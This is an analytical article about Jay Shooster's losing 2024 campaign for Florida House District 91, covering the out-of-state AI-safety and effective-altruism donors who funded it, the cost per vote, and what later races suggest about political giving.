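# AI-safety donors and Jay Shooster's 2024 campaign for the Florida House

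## The candidate, the district and an earlier defeat, 2022 to June 2023

Jay Shooster, a consumer-protection lawyer from Boca Raton, ran in 2024 as the Democratic candidate for District 91 of the Florida House of Representatives. Many of his largest donors worked in AI safety or belonged to the effective altruism movement, and most of these lived outside Florida. Shooster spent several times as much as the Republican incumbent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman, and lost by nine points.

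AI safety is technical or political work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Its members have traditionally concentrated on global poverty, animal suffering, and risks to humanity's survival, which many of them believe include advanced AI. They usually give to charities and research groups, and more recently have also given to candidates for office. The Shooster campaign is useful to study because it was small, well documented and expensive for its size. The practical question is whether a scattered group of donors can get a sympathetic candidate elected to a state legislature, and what they can learn from one lost race about trying again.

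### Shooster's work before the campaign

Shooster grew up in Coral Springs, in the county south of the district, studied philosophy and political science at the University of Florida, and graduated from New York University's law school in 2016. His early legal work was mostly in human rights and national security. *Jay Shooster*, his contributor page at the online law journal Just Security, where he was an associate editor, lists research for human-rights scholar Philip Alston, work on policing policy with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and internships with the US Justice Department's National Security Division and federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He was also advising animal advocacy organizations on legal strategy.

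Shooster's tie to effective altruism goes back to those years. ARZone, an animal-rights podcast, invited him and the psychologist Casey Taft to talk about effective altruism and the animal advocacy community. According to the biography that accompanied the episode, Shooster had a fellowship at NYU, had worked at the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues to win legal rights for animals, and was on the legal working group of the activist network Direct Action Everywhere. Those details date the recording to about 2016 or 2017, some six years before he first ran for office. After the election, Dani Habtom called him "an EA", the usual shorthand for a member of the movement, when announcing a talk by Shooster to its San Francisco group.

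By 2023 Shooster was practicing consumer law for environmental, labor and animal-welfare groups. Animals cannot sue over how a company treats them, but consumer law gives lawyers another way to act against the company, by challenging its claims that its food is safe or sustainable as deceptive to shoppers. In the candidate survey in Ballotpedia's *Jay Shooster*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American elections, he wrote that his work had led to the removal of numerous misleading marketing claims. He named no cases, so the survey is weak evidence of how many claims were removed.

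When Shooster entered the race in June 2023, Florida Politics, a news site that covers the state's campaigns, described him as an Artificial Intelligence Fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind. It also reported, from the campaign's news release, that he had advocated responsible regulation of AI. The center, led by the philosopher Susan Schneider, has interests beyond policy. *The Technological Future*, a university article introducing the center, opens with the question of whether a person who keeps enhancing the brain with AI would at some point cease to exist. In November 2026 the university also listed a fellow in "Artificial Intelligence and Global Catastrophic Risk", a concern of AI safety, among the center's members. Press accounts of Shooster's fellowship give its title and general aim but mention no paper or proposal that came out of it.

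### What he told voters

Shooster ran a fairly ordinary Democratic campaign for Florida at the time. "Tallahassee has become too extreme for the people it represents," he told Florida Politics at the launch, referring to the state capital. He went on to complain about its record on women's rights, public education, property insurance, the environment and guns. His biography mentioned AI, but it was not among these complaints.

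The survey, which he submitted to Ballotpedia in September 2024, has the same balance. Shooster listed abortion, property insurance and gun violence as his main themes. He promised to keep politicians out of abortion decisions, which he thought belonged to women and their doctors. Insurance was the theme closest to his own work. He accused the legislature of giving insurers a billion-dollar bailout and making it easier for them to deny valid claims, while Floridians kept paying the highest rates in the country. He also named the Insurance & Banking Subcommittee as one of the committees he most wanted to join. On guns, he backed background checks and a ban on assault weapons, and he opposed letting 18-year-olds buy assault rifles.

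Shooster discussed AI further down, in four sentences of an answer about the policy areas he cared about, after abortion and the cost of living. He called himself "passionate about the regulation of AI in the state of Florida", mentioned the fellowship, and said he wanted "policies that promote safe and ethical AI development". In the last sentence, he said he hoped schools would make Florida a leader in the responsible use of AI.

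Almost any candidate in either party could have agreed with that. Shooster proposed no testing requirement, liability rule or new agency, and he did not say which harms he had in mind. A reader who knew effective altruism might still have recognized some of the wording, though most voters in Boca Raton would have had no reason to. He called AI "potentially transformative", a standard phrase in the movement's writing about AI, and in another answer he hoped to leave a legacy of solutions to "extremely important and neglected problems". Effective altruists commonly choose causes by their importance, their neglectedness and whether extra effort would make progress.

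Florida Politics' *Peggy Gossett-Seidman aims to fend off better-funded challenger Jay Shooster*, a profile of the race from its final week, adds one item to the platform. Shooster said that Florida should "lead the way" in publicly investing in technology, including AI and "alternative proteins" (substitutes for meat and other animal products). Public investment in AI is compatible with regulating it, but it is hardly what a donor worried about catastrophe would ask for first. Shooster may have gone into more detail with the newspapers' editorial boards (the South Florida Sun-Sentinel endorsed him, the Palm Beach Post his opponent). Going by the survey and the profile alone, a donor who backed him for the sake of AI safety was trusting Shooster himself, based on his history in the movement, the fellowship and perhaps private conversation.

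Shooster could have taken a public position on an artificial intelligence bill that a state senator filed in December 2023, during the campaign. The Florida Senate's *SB 972* (2023) would have created a council on AI, required each state agency to inventory the automated decision systems it used or was buying, and barred cities and counties from regulating AI themselves. The bill died in committee the following March. Judging by its provisions, much of a new member's work on AI would probably have concerned government purchasing and which level of government may make the rules.

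### The district as it stood in June 2023

District 91 lies on the Atlantic coast at the southern end of Palm Beach County. Florida's legislature redrew its district maps in 2022. *GOP Primary For Open Seat In State House District 91* (2022), a report by the local radio station WJNO, described the new district as most of Boca Raton and all of neighboring Highland Beach. The district also includes communities west of Boca Raton. Much of this area had long elected Democrats, but the new lines made the district more conservative, and the Democratic incumbent, Emily Slosberg, did not run again.

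That left an open seat. Gossett-Seidman, a former sports journalist on the Highland Beach town commission, ran for it against Andy Thomson, a business attorney and Boca Raton city councilman who called himself a moderate Democrat. WJNO's *Peggy Gossett-Seidman Vs. Andy Thomson In Race For Florida House 91* (2022) reported that she told voters the party in charge in Tallahassee works better with its own members, so the area needed a Republican to get its share of state funding. She was talking about local projects, but the same logic would apply to a Democrat like Shooster hoping to pass an AI law through a Republican legislature.

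Gossett-Seidman won, 52% to 48%. It was the most expensive House race in South Florida that year, and Thomson, the Democrat, had raised substantially more than Gossett-Seidman, according to Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster says he’s raised nearly $300K*. No one from AI safety had yet taken an interest in the seat.

How winnable the district looked in mid-2023 depended on which election one treated as typical. Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 4.5 points in 2020 within the new boundaries. Analysts have to calculate that margin from old precinct results because the district did not yet exist in that shape. In 2022 Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, carried it by about 9 points, a swing of almost 14 points in two years.

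| Contest | Year | Margin in District 91 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2020 | Democrat by 4.5 points |
| Governor | 2022 | Republican by 9.2 points |
| State House | 2022 | Republican by 3.5 points |

In 2022 Thomson lost by 3.5 points, while the Democrat at the top of the ticket lost the same voters by 9.2, so a few thousand people must have split their ballots or skipped one of the contests. A hopeful Democrat could read 2022 as an exceptional Republican year and expect a presidential electorate to look more like that of 2020. The Capitolist called the seat a toss-up in *Upstart Jay Shooster’s HD91 campaign largely underwritten by out-of-state tech, healthcare dollars*, published in July 2023. The Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee (DLCC), the national party's arm for state legislatures, later made Shooster one of its Spotlight candidates, according to DLCC's *Jay Shooster*.

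The less hopeful view of Shooster's chances was based partly on the incumbent's record. Gossett-Seidman had voted against Florida's ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy, which made abortion, Shooster's leading issue, less effective against her. He responded by criticizing her support for the earlier 15-week ban, which had no exceptions for rape or incest, and her vote to let people carry concealed guns without a permit.

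### How money reaches a Florida candidate

Florida limits what a person or company may give to a candidate's own campaign account. It sets no limit on gifts to a political committee, which can spend the money on advertising for the candidate, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026), a report on a later race for governor. In the autumn of 2024, many of the donors to Shooster and to Gossett-Seidman gave exactly $1,000, the pattern that a cap at that figure would produce. The lists of donors also included a few much larger gifts.

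Shooster used both routes from the beginning. In his first announcement, he reported nearly $70,000 in his campaign account and more than $220,000 in a political committee, Future Leaders Florida, so about three-quarters of the early money came through the uncapped route. Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster crosses $800K raised, spends almost half that in a month* reported that he added a second committee, New Future Leaders Florida, in August 2024. Such committees made it unusually easy for a California donor with $10,000 to give to put it into a state legislative race. In a congressional race, the law caps gifts to the candidate, and anyone who wants to spend more has to go through a super PAC, which can raise and spend without limit but cannot coordinate with the campaign.

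Shooster's early donors were easy to identify. They gave to his committee in their own names, and reporters had published those names by July 2023, before the campaign account's first report was due. Although committees have to report their donors, money can be harder to trace when committees pass it among themselves. The political scientist Aubrey Jewett told Suncoast Searchlight that this practice is in some ways "a form of political money laundering".

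Florida bars sitting legislators from raising money while the legislature is in session, and the 2023 session ran until May. That rule explains some of the gap between the two candidates' totals that July, when Gossett-Seidman had $11,500 on hand.

### The Oregon primary of 2022

Donors from the same community had earlier spent far more money backing another candidate, Carrick Flynn. Flynn had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two centers that study the risks of new technology. In 2022 Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat, Oregon's 6th district, on a platform of preventing the next pandemic. Supporters reasoned that Congress had barely funded the Biden administration's $65 billion plan for this, and that a single member who made it a top priority might advance it.

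Individuals gave Flynn hard money, which is capped, publicly disclosed and goes directly to a candidate. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried largely funded, spent about $10 million. Together, these sources made Flynn's primary campaign one of the best funded in American history. Flynn lost in May 2022 with about half as many votes as the winner.

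Jeff Kaufman's *Coming around to political donations* (2026) describes hard-money donations to Flynn's campaign from a donor's point of view. Kaufman's household had not given to a political campaign since college and normally preferred to give through charitable funds, whose staff have time to compare opportunities. Campaign finance rules make that unworkable for donations to candidates, so each donor has to judge the race alone or rely on friends. Kaufman was doubtful at first, was persuaded after much discussion, and gave six days later. Kaufman later wrote that Flynn lost, "and not for lack of funding".

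After the defeat, effective altruists argued over whether to pursue elected office, and some held that the movement should stay out of it. Shooster's race the following year differed from Flynn's in ways that should have helped him. He had no Democratic opponent (the party canceled its primary), so he could save his money for the contest against a Republican. By July 2023 he had endorsements from a member of Congress, two state senators and two state representatives. A state House race also costs much less than one for Congress, so a few dozen people giving several thousand dollars each could match what a super PAC had spent in Oregon, relative to the size of the race. Future Leaders Florida had been accepting their donations since April, two months before Shooster announced his candidacy.

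## Who paid for the campaign, and the criticism of out-of-state money

Shooster had raised nearly $300,000 by July 11, 2023, about a month after he entered the race. Geggis (2023), in *Boca Raton lawyer Jay Shooster has nearly $300K*, expected the race to be as expensive as the one in 2022, when the Democrat, Thomson, raised $424,297 and lent his campaign another $30,000. Shooster passed that total by the end of March 2024 and finished with almost $1.1 million, according to Rich Pollack of the Coastal Star, a local newspaper.

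| Date | Shooster, raised to date | Gossett-Seidman, raised to date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2023 | over $370,000 | $27,500 |
| March 31, 2024 | over $516,000 | $52,000 (to December 31) |
| August 30, 2024 | over $676,000 | just over $140,000 |
| October 4, 2024 | over $800,000 | $226,500 |
| October 29, 2024 | $895,000 | close to $250,000 |
| After the election | almost $1.1 million | just over $338,000 |

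More than a quarter of Shooster's final sum had come in by early July 2023, when probably few people in the district had heard of him. Fundraising then slowed. He raised $84,355 from July to September, in 255 donations of $1 to $5,000, Florida Politics reported. In the last three months of the year he raised about $41,000. All 84 of those donations came from individuals, and the average was $493, according to Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster enters 2024 with $378K war chest for HD 91 bid*. The early money probably came from people who already knew Shooster or had heard about him from friends.

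### Three accounts and one total

Shooster divided the money between his campaign account, which could take at most $1,000 from a donor, and his two committees, which had no cap. In March 2024 Florida Politics reported $195,000 in the campaign account and $320,000 in Future Leaders Florida, his only committee at the time. In late August Florida Politics' *2 Boca Raton City Council members back Jay Shooster in HD 91* reported about $305,000 for the campaign account, including a $25,000 loan from Shooster, and $371,000 for Future Leaders Florida. Future Leaders Florida had taken in well over half of its $371,000 by July 2023.

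Ballotpedia gives a much lower total for the whole race, $580,932, which probably covers only the campaign account. The figure comes from disclosures by candidates and parties, and Ballotpedia warns that such data may cover only part of the money spent on a candidate's behalf. Transparency USA's *Future Leaders Florida*, a page of totals from the first committee's filings, lists another $389,198. Together they come to about $970,000, and the second committee presumably supplied the rest of the higher total.

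The first committee also transferred $150,000 to the second, so the combined receipts of all three accounts count that money twice unless the transfer is subtracted. Pollack does not break down the $1.1 million, so it is unclear whether it includes some double counting. Donors themselves gave between about $970,000 and $1.1 million.

Shooster passed some of this money on to his party. Florida Politics reported that he spent $378,000 between September 7 and October 4, 2024, and that his largest payment was $175,000 to the Florida Democratic House Campaign Committee, the party's fund for state House races. He paid a California firm $166,000 for advertising in the same period. Transparency USA shows $100,000 going to the party fund from Future Leaders Florida, so at least $75,000 must have come from his other accounts.

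The party fund probably spent some of the $175,000 on Shooster's race. Broadcasters have to publish records of the political advertising they sell, and the federal communications regulator's index of those records, FCC's *Political Files*, includes a file from late October 2024 under the fund's name. The file's title names Shooster and Tom Keen, another Democratic candidate for the House. The index does not show how much the fund paid or how it divided the advertising time between them. A donor who cared only about putting Shooster in office may therefore have paid for other Democrats' campaigns too. If none of the transfer was spent on his race, about a sixth of everything he raised went elsewhere. Republicans used their party in a similar way, and the index has a folder for advertising in which their House campaign committee grouped Gossett-Seidman with two other candidates.

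### Donors from AI and effective altruism

Press reports identify four donors with a public role in AI or effective altruism. Todor Markov, a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave $10,000 in the campaign's first months, according to The Capitolist. Evan Hubinger gave $5,000, the largest check the campaign received in April and May 2024. Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster leads April-May fundraising push for HD 91 with $32K haul* described Hubinger as a California research scientist and a member of the effective altruism movement, but did not name an employer.

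The two largest contributions of September and early October 2024 also came from Californians in the movement. Eli Rose, a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, gave $8,000. Eric Neyman, who gave $5,000, was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

Those four gifts total $28,000, or about 2.5% of $1.1 million. Transparency USA lists a total of $10,000 from Hubinger, who evidently made a second gift that the article did not cover. That gift brings the total to $33,000, or 3%.

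The share from the effective altruist community as a whole was surely well above 3%, but the reporting does not support a more exact figure. In the last week of the race, Florida Politics wrote that a "significant chunk" of Shooster's money had come from out-of-state donors, many of them effective altruists, but it gave no number. Reporters could see donors' names, and often their cities and occupations, but filings don't record whether a donor is an effective altruist. The software engineers in Brooklyn and Pittsburgh who gave to Shooster in 2023 may have been effective altruists, friends of his, or Democrats who wanted to win a seat in Florida. By early October 2024, more than half of his nearly 1,400 contributions had come from outside the state, a count that includes all of these donors.

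The ten largest donors that Transparency USA lists for Future Leaders Florida gave a total of $120,000, nearly a third of what the committee received. A very small group can start a state House campaign if its members are willing to write checks of $10,000 or more. The federal cap kept Flynn's individual donors from writing checks that large in the Oregon race.

### Why they gave

A donor's job in AI is at best a clue to why they gave. A researcher at an AI company could easily have supported Shooster for his animal-welfare work. The Humane Society Legislative Fund, which backs candidates on animal issues, gave him $1,000.

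Other donors had no visible connection to either subject. Ban Assault Weapons Now, a committee that survivors and victims' relatives founded after the mass shootings in Parkland and Orlando, gave $2,500. The Florida Pipe Trades Council and the political arm of Equality Florida, an LGBTQ rights group, gave $1,000 each, and an imaging company in Boca Raton gave $5,000. The incoming Democratic leader of the state Senate gave $1,000, and the county's outgoing state attorney gave $100. Democrats outside Florida also had a separate reason to take an interest, because the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee had put Shooster on its Spotlight list.

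Even a donor who puts AI first may have several reasons for giving. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman later asked others to support the New York legislator for reasons that included his honesty, his plans to protect American democracy and his record on animal welfare, as well as AI safety. Shooster's donors may have reasoned similarly, but the record shows who gave, not what they were asked. The talk Habtom announced after the election, on why political donations are "extremely high impact" for effective altruists in the United States, is poor evidence of what Shooster told donors during the campaign.

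### The Capitolist's criticism

In July 2023, The Capitolist reported that only six of the 49 donations reported by Future Leaders Florida came from Florida, and that four of those six donors had the surname Shooster. It also found that Shooster's top contributors all lived out of state and worked in technology or healthcare. The largest were a New York nurse practitioner, who gave $20,000, and a New Jersey medical practice, which gave $15,000. Shooster did not respond to the site's requests for comment.

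The count of 49 is correct, but the claim about the top contributors is wrong. Florida Politics, reporting on the same filings, listed a $10,000 check from a Boca Raton retiree, as large as the gifts from Markov and several others whom The Capitolist named. It also listed $10,000 from a student in Palo Alto, California, who did not fit the description of tech and healthcare workers. The correction helps Shooster less than it might, because the retiree shared his surname and was probably one of the four donors The Capitolist had already counted. If the retiree was a relative, the check is weak evidence of support among Shooster's neighbors.

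A fairer complaint about the article is that it covered only the committee. The campaign account, where smaller local gifts were more likely to go, had not yet filed its first report. Out-of-state donors made 43 of the committee's first 49 gifts, or 88%, but only somewhat more than half of the gifts to all the accounts by October 2024. Their share of the dollars given by October was probably higher, since most of the largest known checks came from New York and California.

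Shooster's public statements did not address where his donors lived. In July he said his message about extremism in Tallahassee was "really resonating with people." In October he said he was pleased to see his vision "striking a chord with the voters in Palm Beach County," describing a quarter in which his two largest checks had come from Los Angeles and San Francisco.

Shooster could have cited the more than 80 personal checks he received in April and May 2024 as better evidence of local support. Florida Politics found that the overwhelming majority of those donors lived in South Florida. But he raised only $32,000 in those two months, about 3% of his final total, and Hubinger's gift made up nearly a sixth of that $32,000.

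The local endorsements are more persuasive, because the endorsers had to keep working in Palm Beach County whatever happened to Shooster. Representative Lois Frankel, the county's teachers' union and the regional AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, joined the officeholders who had backed him in 2023. Thomson, who knew what it took to compete for the seat, also endorsed him. They evidently saw him as a normal Democratic candidate with unusually good fundraising, not as an outsider sent by Californians.

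### The incumbent's donors

Gossett-Seidman raised her money much closer to home, though often from organizations. Florida Politics found that only three of her 23 contributions in the last quarter of 2023 came from people. She took $3,500 from Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby funded mostly by six companies: the sugar producers Florida Crystals and U.S. Sugar, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, the utility Florida Power & Light, Walt Disney World and the health insurer Florida Blue.

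Some of her money also came from out of state. Duke Energy, a North Carolina-based utility, gave her $5,000 in the autumn of 2024, the same amount that Neyman gave Shooster. Nearly all of the more than 40 people who wrote her checks in that period lived in Florida. Over the whole campaign, the overwhelming majority of her contributions came from residents, companies and political groups in the state, most of them based in Palm Beach County. Although the two candidates' fundraising differed, Duke Energy's check suggests that a donor's address is a crude guide to what the donor wants, since a utility has a direct financial interest in state law wherever its headquarters are.

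### Whom a legislator answers to

The general case against distant donors is about accountability. A member of the Florida House has to run again every two years and needs money each time, so one who depends on Californians has a reason to please them. Those donors would not live under the laws he passed. Most of his votes would concern insurance, schools, guns and the budget, and a donor who chose him for his interest in AI might not care how he cast them. *EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*, a post about the Flynn campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, similarly describes little overlap between the movement's concerns and those of American politics. It also criticizes effective altruists for not having seriously studied how to bring about political change.

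The mismatch between Shooster's donors and local voters was sharpest on AI, because he had told voters so little about it that they could hardly judge whether they agreed with the donors. A donor in San Francisco and a Democrat in Boca Raton probably wanted much the same from him on abortion or guns.

The case for out-of-state donations is that people should be free to support a cause wherever it has a chance. AI systems built in California are used in Florida, so people in both states have an interest in how legislators deal with them. Some causes also have few likely donors in any one district. Shooster told Ballotpedia that he wanted to advocate for "causes that don't necessarily have a powerful interest group behind them". Farm animals and the victims of future disasters can't donate to campaigns. If candidates could raise money only from their own districts, established local industries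 would have an even larger advantage over such causes. Residents still choose the winner, wherever the campaign's money comes from.

One weakness of this defense is that a few dozen people who give large sums to the same candidate are themselves an interest group, even if they expect no profit. Some may also have a financial stake, because employees of AI companies can gain or lose from AI regulation, though nothing in the record suggests that Markov gave for this reason. Because Shooster never held office, nobody can check whether his donors would have influenced him. The Capitolist showed where his early money came from, but not that he had promised anything in return.

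The argument that residents have the last word also depends on their hearing about the money. Florida Politics had named Rose and Neyman and described their ties to effective altruism before the election, so Gossett-Seidman could have attacked Shooster over them, but the press coverage shows no sign that she did. *Did Peggy Gossett-Seidman's son try to infiltrate Jay Shooster's campaign?*, a Florida Politics article about an accusation that the son denied, quotes his reply to a Future Leaders Florida mailer attacking her record on abortion. He named the committee and defended her votes, but the quoted passage does not mention who funded it. She may have raised the subject in her own mailers and television advertisements without reporters noticing.

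After she won, Gossett-Seidman gave Pollack other reasons for the result: her work in Tallahassee, knocking on doors, and the many friends and colleagues "who know me from having lived here so long."

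## The defeat of November 2024 and what it shows about money

Gossett-Seidman won by 8,807 votes on November 5, 2024. She received 52,858 votes (54.5%) and Shooster 44,051 (45.5%), according to Ballotpedia. Shooster had spent about $953,000 and Gossett-Seidman about $232,000, according to Pollack. That is roughly $22 for each vote he received and $4 for each vote she received.

Both spending figures are rough. Shooster's may include the $175,000 he gave to his party's House fund, and without that he spent about $18 a vote. Gossett-Seidman's may leave out some of the help, part of it in kind, that Florida Politics reported she was getting from the state and county Republican parties. She finished with about $106,000 unspent, nearly a third of what she raised. Some of that probably came too late to use, since her fundraising total rose by almost $90,000 after October 29. Even so, Shooster probably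 had around three times as much to spend.

The donors wanted a seat and did not get it, so in that sense the money failed. Whether it won Shooster additional votes is a separate question, which can't be answered from the cost per vote he received.

### What an extra vote cost

Most of the people who voted for Shooster would have voted for any Democrat. Thomson received about 36,400 votes in the same district in 2022, when fewer people voted. Dividing Shooster's total spending by his total votes therefore credits the campaign with tens of thousands of votes it did not have to win.

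The relevant measure for a donor is the cost per net vote, the extra spending needed to improve a candidate's margin by one vote. Bringing one more supporter to the polls improves the margin by one, while persuading one of the opponent's voters to switch improves it by two, so about 4,400 switchers would have tied this race.

We can only estimate how Shooster would have done had he spent no more than Gossett-Seidman. One way is to assume a cost per net vote and work backwards from the $721,000 by which he outspent her.

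| Assumed cost per net vote | Net votes gained from the extra $721,000 | Shooster's loss without it | Further spending needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7,210 | 16.5 points | $0.9 million |
| $300 | 2,403 | 11.6 points | $2.6 million |
| $1,000 | 721 | 9.8 points | $8.8 million |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because they are based on a constant cost per vote. A campaign usually reaches the easiest voters first, so later votes tend to cost more.

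The result is evidence against a cost as low as $50 per extra vote. At that cost, Shooster would have lost by about 24 points without the extra money, which is hard to believe in a district that DeSantis carried by nine in 2022. We can learn much less from the result about costs between $100 and $1,000, because a Democrat with an ordinary budget could plausibly have lost by 10 or 12 points in 2024, and perhaps by 16.

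### Comparisons with 2022 and with the top of the ticket

Thomson also outraised Gossett-Seidman and lost, 52% to 48%. Shooster raised more than twice as much as Thomson had but lost by more than twice the margin. Thomson carried 35 of the district's 72 precincts, and Shooster carried 19. Shooster's share of the vote was lower than Thomson's in nearly every precinct, including some that both men won comfortably. Such a uniform decline suggests a cause that affected the whole district rather than a mistake in one neighborhood.

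About 21,500 more people voted in the race in 2024 than in 2022, and Gossett-Seidman's gain made up nearly two-thirds of the increase. Democrats who had hoped that the presidential-year electorate would resemble 2020's were wrong.

This comparison is a little unfair to Shooster, a first-time candidate running against an incumbent, because Thomson was a sitting city councilman running for an open seat. Florida Politics' *Peggy Gossett-Seidman gets by political novice in Palm Beach County’s HD 91* reports that the Republicans' state organization was investing in the seat, so Thomson's financial advantage was probably smaller than his fundraising suggests. The two defeats show that a Democrat could outraise Gossett-Seidman and still lose, but not how badly either man would have lost with less money.

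A better benchmark would be Kamala Harris's vote inside the district, since she faced the same electorate on the same day. Pollack's report does not give that figure, but it can be roughly estimated. Biden won the district by 4.5 points in 2020, and Trump's statewide margin grew by about 10 points between then and 2024. If District 91 shifted by the same amount, Harris lost it by about five points and Shooster ran about four points behind her. Southeast Florida moved further toward Trump than the state did, so the real gap was probably smaller. I would not read much into an estimate this loose, but it gives little reason to think Shooster ran far ahead of his ticket, as Thomson did in 2022.

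Shooster's performance looks better when compared with the result in another Palm Beach County seat. Trump carried District 87 by more than 10 points in 2024, while the Republican state representative, Mike Caruso, won it by 19, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. If Gossett-Seidman had run as far ahead of Trump as Caruso did, she might have won by 13 or 14 points instead of nine. Shooster's money could be part of the reason she didn't, though one neighboring district is weak evidence.

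### The incumbent's advantages

Gossett-Seidman attributed her win mostly to her record. She told Pollack that voters understood she was "working for them to fulfill the needs of the community." In 2022 she had argued that the area needed a Republican to get its share of the budget, and by 2024 she could point to state money for local projects in Boca Raton and Highland Beach. Pollack put the total at $10.3 million and Florida Politics put it at $12.3 million. Even the lower figure is more than ten times what Shooster spent on his campaign.

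Florida Politics reported that she had also passed eight bills. One, a bipartisan bill that opened grand jury records about Jeffrey Epstein to the public, drew national coverage. Two Democratic state senators who endorsed Shooster, Lori Berman and Tina Polsky, had worked with her on legislation. DeSantis vetoed her bill on reporting water contamination. This record, together with her vote against the six-week abortion ban, made her an awkward target for a campaign against extremism in Tallahassee. The same advertising might have worked better against a Republican who had voted for the ban, so the return on Shooster's spending depended partly on his opponent.

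Voter registration was also moving in her favor. By 2024 Republicans made up 35% of the district's voters and Democrats 32%. If members of both parties turned out at equal rates and voted for their own candidates, Shooster needed about 55% of the remaining third to win, and his result implies that he got about 41%. Higher Republican turnout could account for some of the shortfall. WUSF's *Corey Simon win caps off a dominant GOP showing in Florida* (2024) reported that Republicans did well across the state's legislative races that year, so at least part of the problem was not particular to Shooster.

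None of these explanations involves AI, which was a minor item in Shooster's platform. The result is therefore no evidence of what voters thought about AI safety, or of whether a candidate who campaigned on AI would gain or lose votes.

### Research on spending and votes

Studies of many campaigns, unlike a single race, can compare voters who were exposed to a campaign with similar voters who were not. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) drew on 49 field experiments that did this. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. It found effects in only two rare circumstances: when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters, and when a campaign contacted people long before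 the election, though that effect faded. The estimate concerns persuasion and doesn't measure how many supporters a campaign can bring to the polls.

John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) were more encouraging about advertising in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. Partly by comparing places on either side of the border between two television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising, they found that television advertising affected how people voted, and had a much larger effect in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. They did not cover state legislatures. Voters know even less about legislative candidates than about most of the candidates in the study, which might make advertising more effective. But a House candidate in Boca Raton who buys broadcast time pays to reach viewers across the whole media market,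 and most of them can't vote in District 91.

These findings make it unlikely that $721,000 could have overcome a nine-point deficit, but they are consistent with a modest effect. A gain of one or two points seems a reasonable guess and would put the cost at roughly $370 to $740 per net vote.

### A closer race in the same county

Donors who only wanted another Democrat in the Florida House could have done better elsewhere in Palm Beach County. In District 93, Republican Anne Gerwig beat Democrat Katherine Waldron by 356 votes, 45,938 to 45,582, after a machine recount, according to the county's official results page, *2024 General Election* (2024). Even at $1,000 per net vote, about $357,000 would have reversed the result, half the amount by which Shooster outspent his opponent.

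Nobody knew in 2023 that District 93 would go to a recount. A party can handle that uncertainty by spreading its money over many close districts and expecting to win some of them. Donors who wanted to support Shooster in particular couldn't do this, because they had to accept his district, his opponent and the year he ran. Choosing the candidate first would have had this disadvantage even if every dollar had been well spent.

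### District 91 in 2026

Democrat Emily Gregory won the March 2026 special election to replace Caruso in District 87 by 17,124 votes to 16,323, according to the Florida Department of State's *2026 Special Election* (2026). Caruso had won by 19 points sixteen months earlier, so the swing was about 21 points, more than twice Shooster's losing margin. Special elections have low turnout and there was no incumbent on the ballot, so the swing overstates how far ordinary voters had moved. It still suggests that the political climate in the year a state House candidate runs can matter more than any sum the candidate is likely to raise.

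On the same day, Democrat Brian Nathan won a state Senate seat in Tampa that Trump had carried by eight points. The Florida Democratic Party (2026) claimed that Nathan's opponent outspent him ten to one. The party has an obvious interest in making this claim, but if the ratio is roughly right, Nathan overcame a far larger financial disadvantage than Gossett-Seidman had faced.

In November 2026 the Republicans lost their two-thirds majority in the state House, so they could no longer override a governor's veto or bypass the legislature's rules without Democratic votes (Turner, *Florida Republicans loses supermajority in state House*, 2026). Democrats took six seats in Central Florida alone (Greenberg, *Florida voters break GOP supermajority in House*, 2026). They also won a coastal seat that no Democrat had won in half a century, in Broward County, just south of Palm Beach County (WLRN, *Democrat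 Michael Ferguson flips Florida HD-100 in Broward in historic victory*, 2026).

Gossett-Seidman was running again in District 91. By June, two Democrats, Luis Garcia and Alexander Lambridis, had entered the race against her, according to Stet News' *2026 midterms* (2026). Garcia became the nominee. The official August primary results from Florida Election Watch list no contest between the two, so Lambridis had presumably withdrawn.

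Garcia was a very different candidate from Shooster. ActBlue's *Luis Garcia*, his page on the Democratic fundraising platform, describes him as a 59-year-old retired firefighter and lifelong South Floridian. On it, he asks for donations, volunteers and social media shares, and gives a phone number for voicemail.

The comparison with Shooster is incomplete without Garcia's vote and spending in November. If Garcia came much closer than nine points on a small budget, the political climate of 2024 probably lost Shooster more votes than his money gained him. If Garcia did no better in a good year for Democrats, Shooster's 45.5% would look more respectable, and Gossett-Seidman's personal support in the district would look stronger.

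## The case for funding state legislators, and how it fared in 2025 and 2026

Nine months after his defeat, Shooster was encouraging other effective altruists to give to candidates. On August 23, 2025, he spoke to the movement's San Francisco group about why political donations from members living in the United States do an unusual amount of good. The event notice, *Jay Shooster Talk*, does not include his argument.

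Others soon made the case in writing for different candidates. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who had given Shooster $5,000 a year earlier, published a long analysis urging AI-safety donors to support Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Neyman and others also recommended Scott Wiener, a California state senator who entered a congressional race the same week. They were not defending the money spent in District 91, and only some of their reasoning applies to Shooster's race.

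### Why state legislators, and why individual donors

Supporters of these candidates point out that states have passed AI laws while Congress has stalled. Neyman thought no major AI safety bill could pass Congress in the political climate of 2025. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in weakened form in December 2025, and Wiener wrote California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to plan for preventing catastrophes. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that the two laws have become models for bills in several other states. Florida's Republican legislature made the state a much worse prospect for a Democrat.

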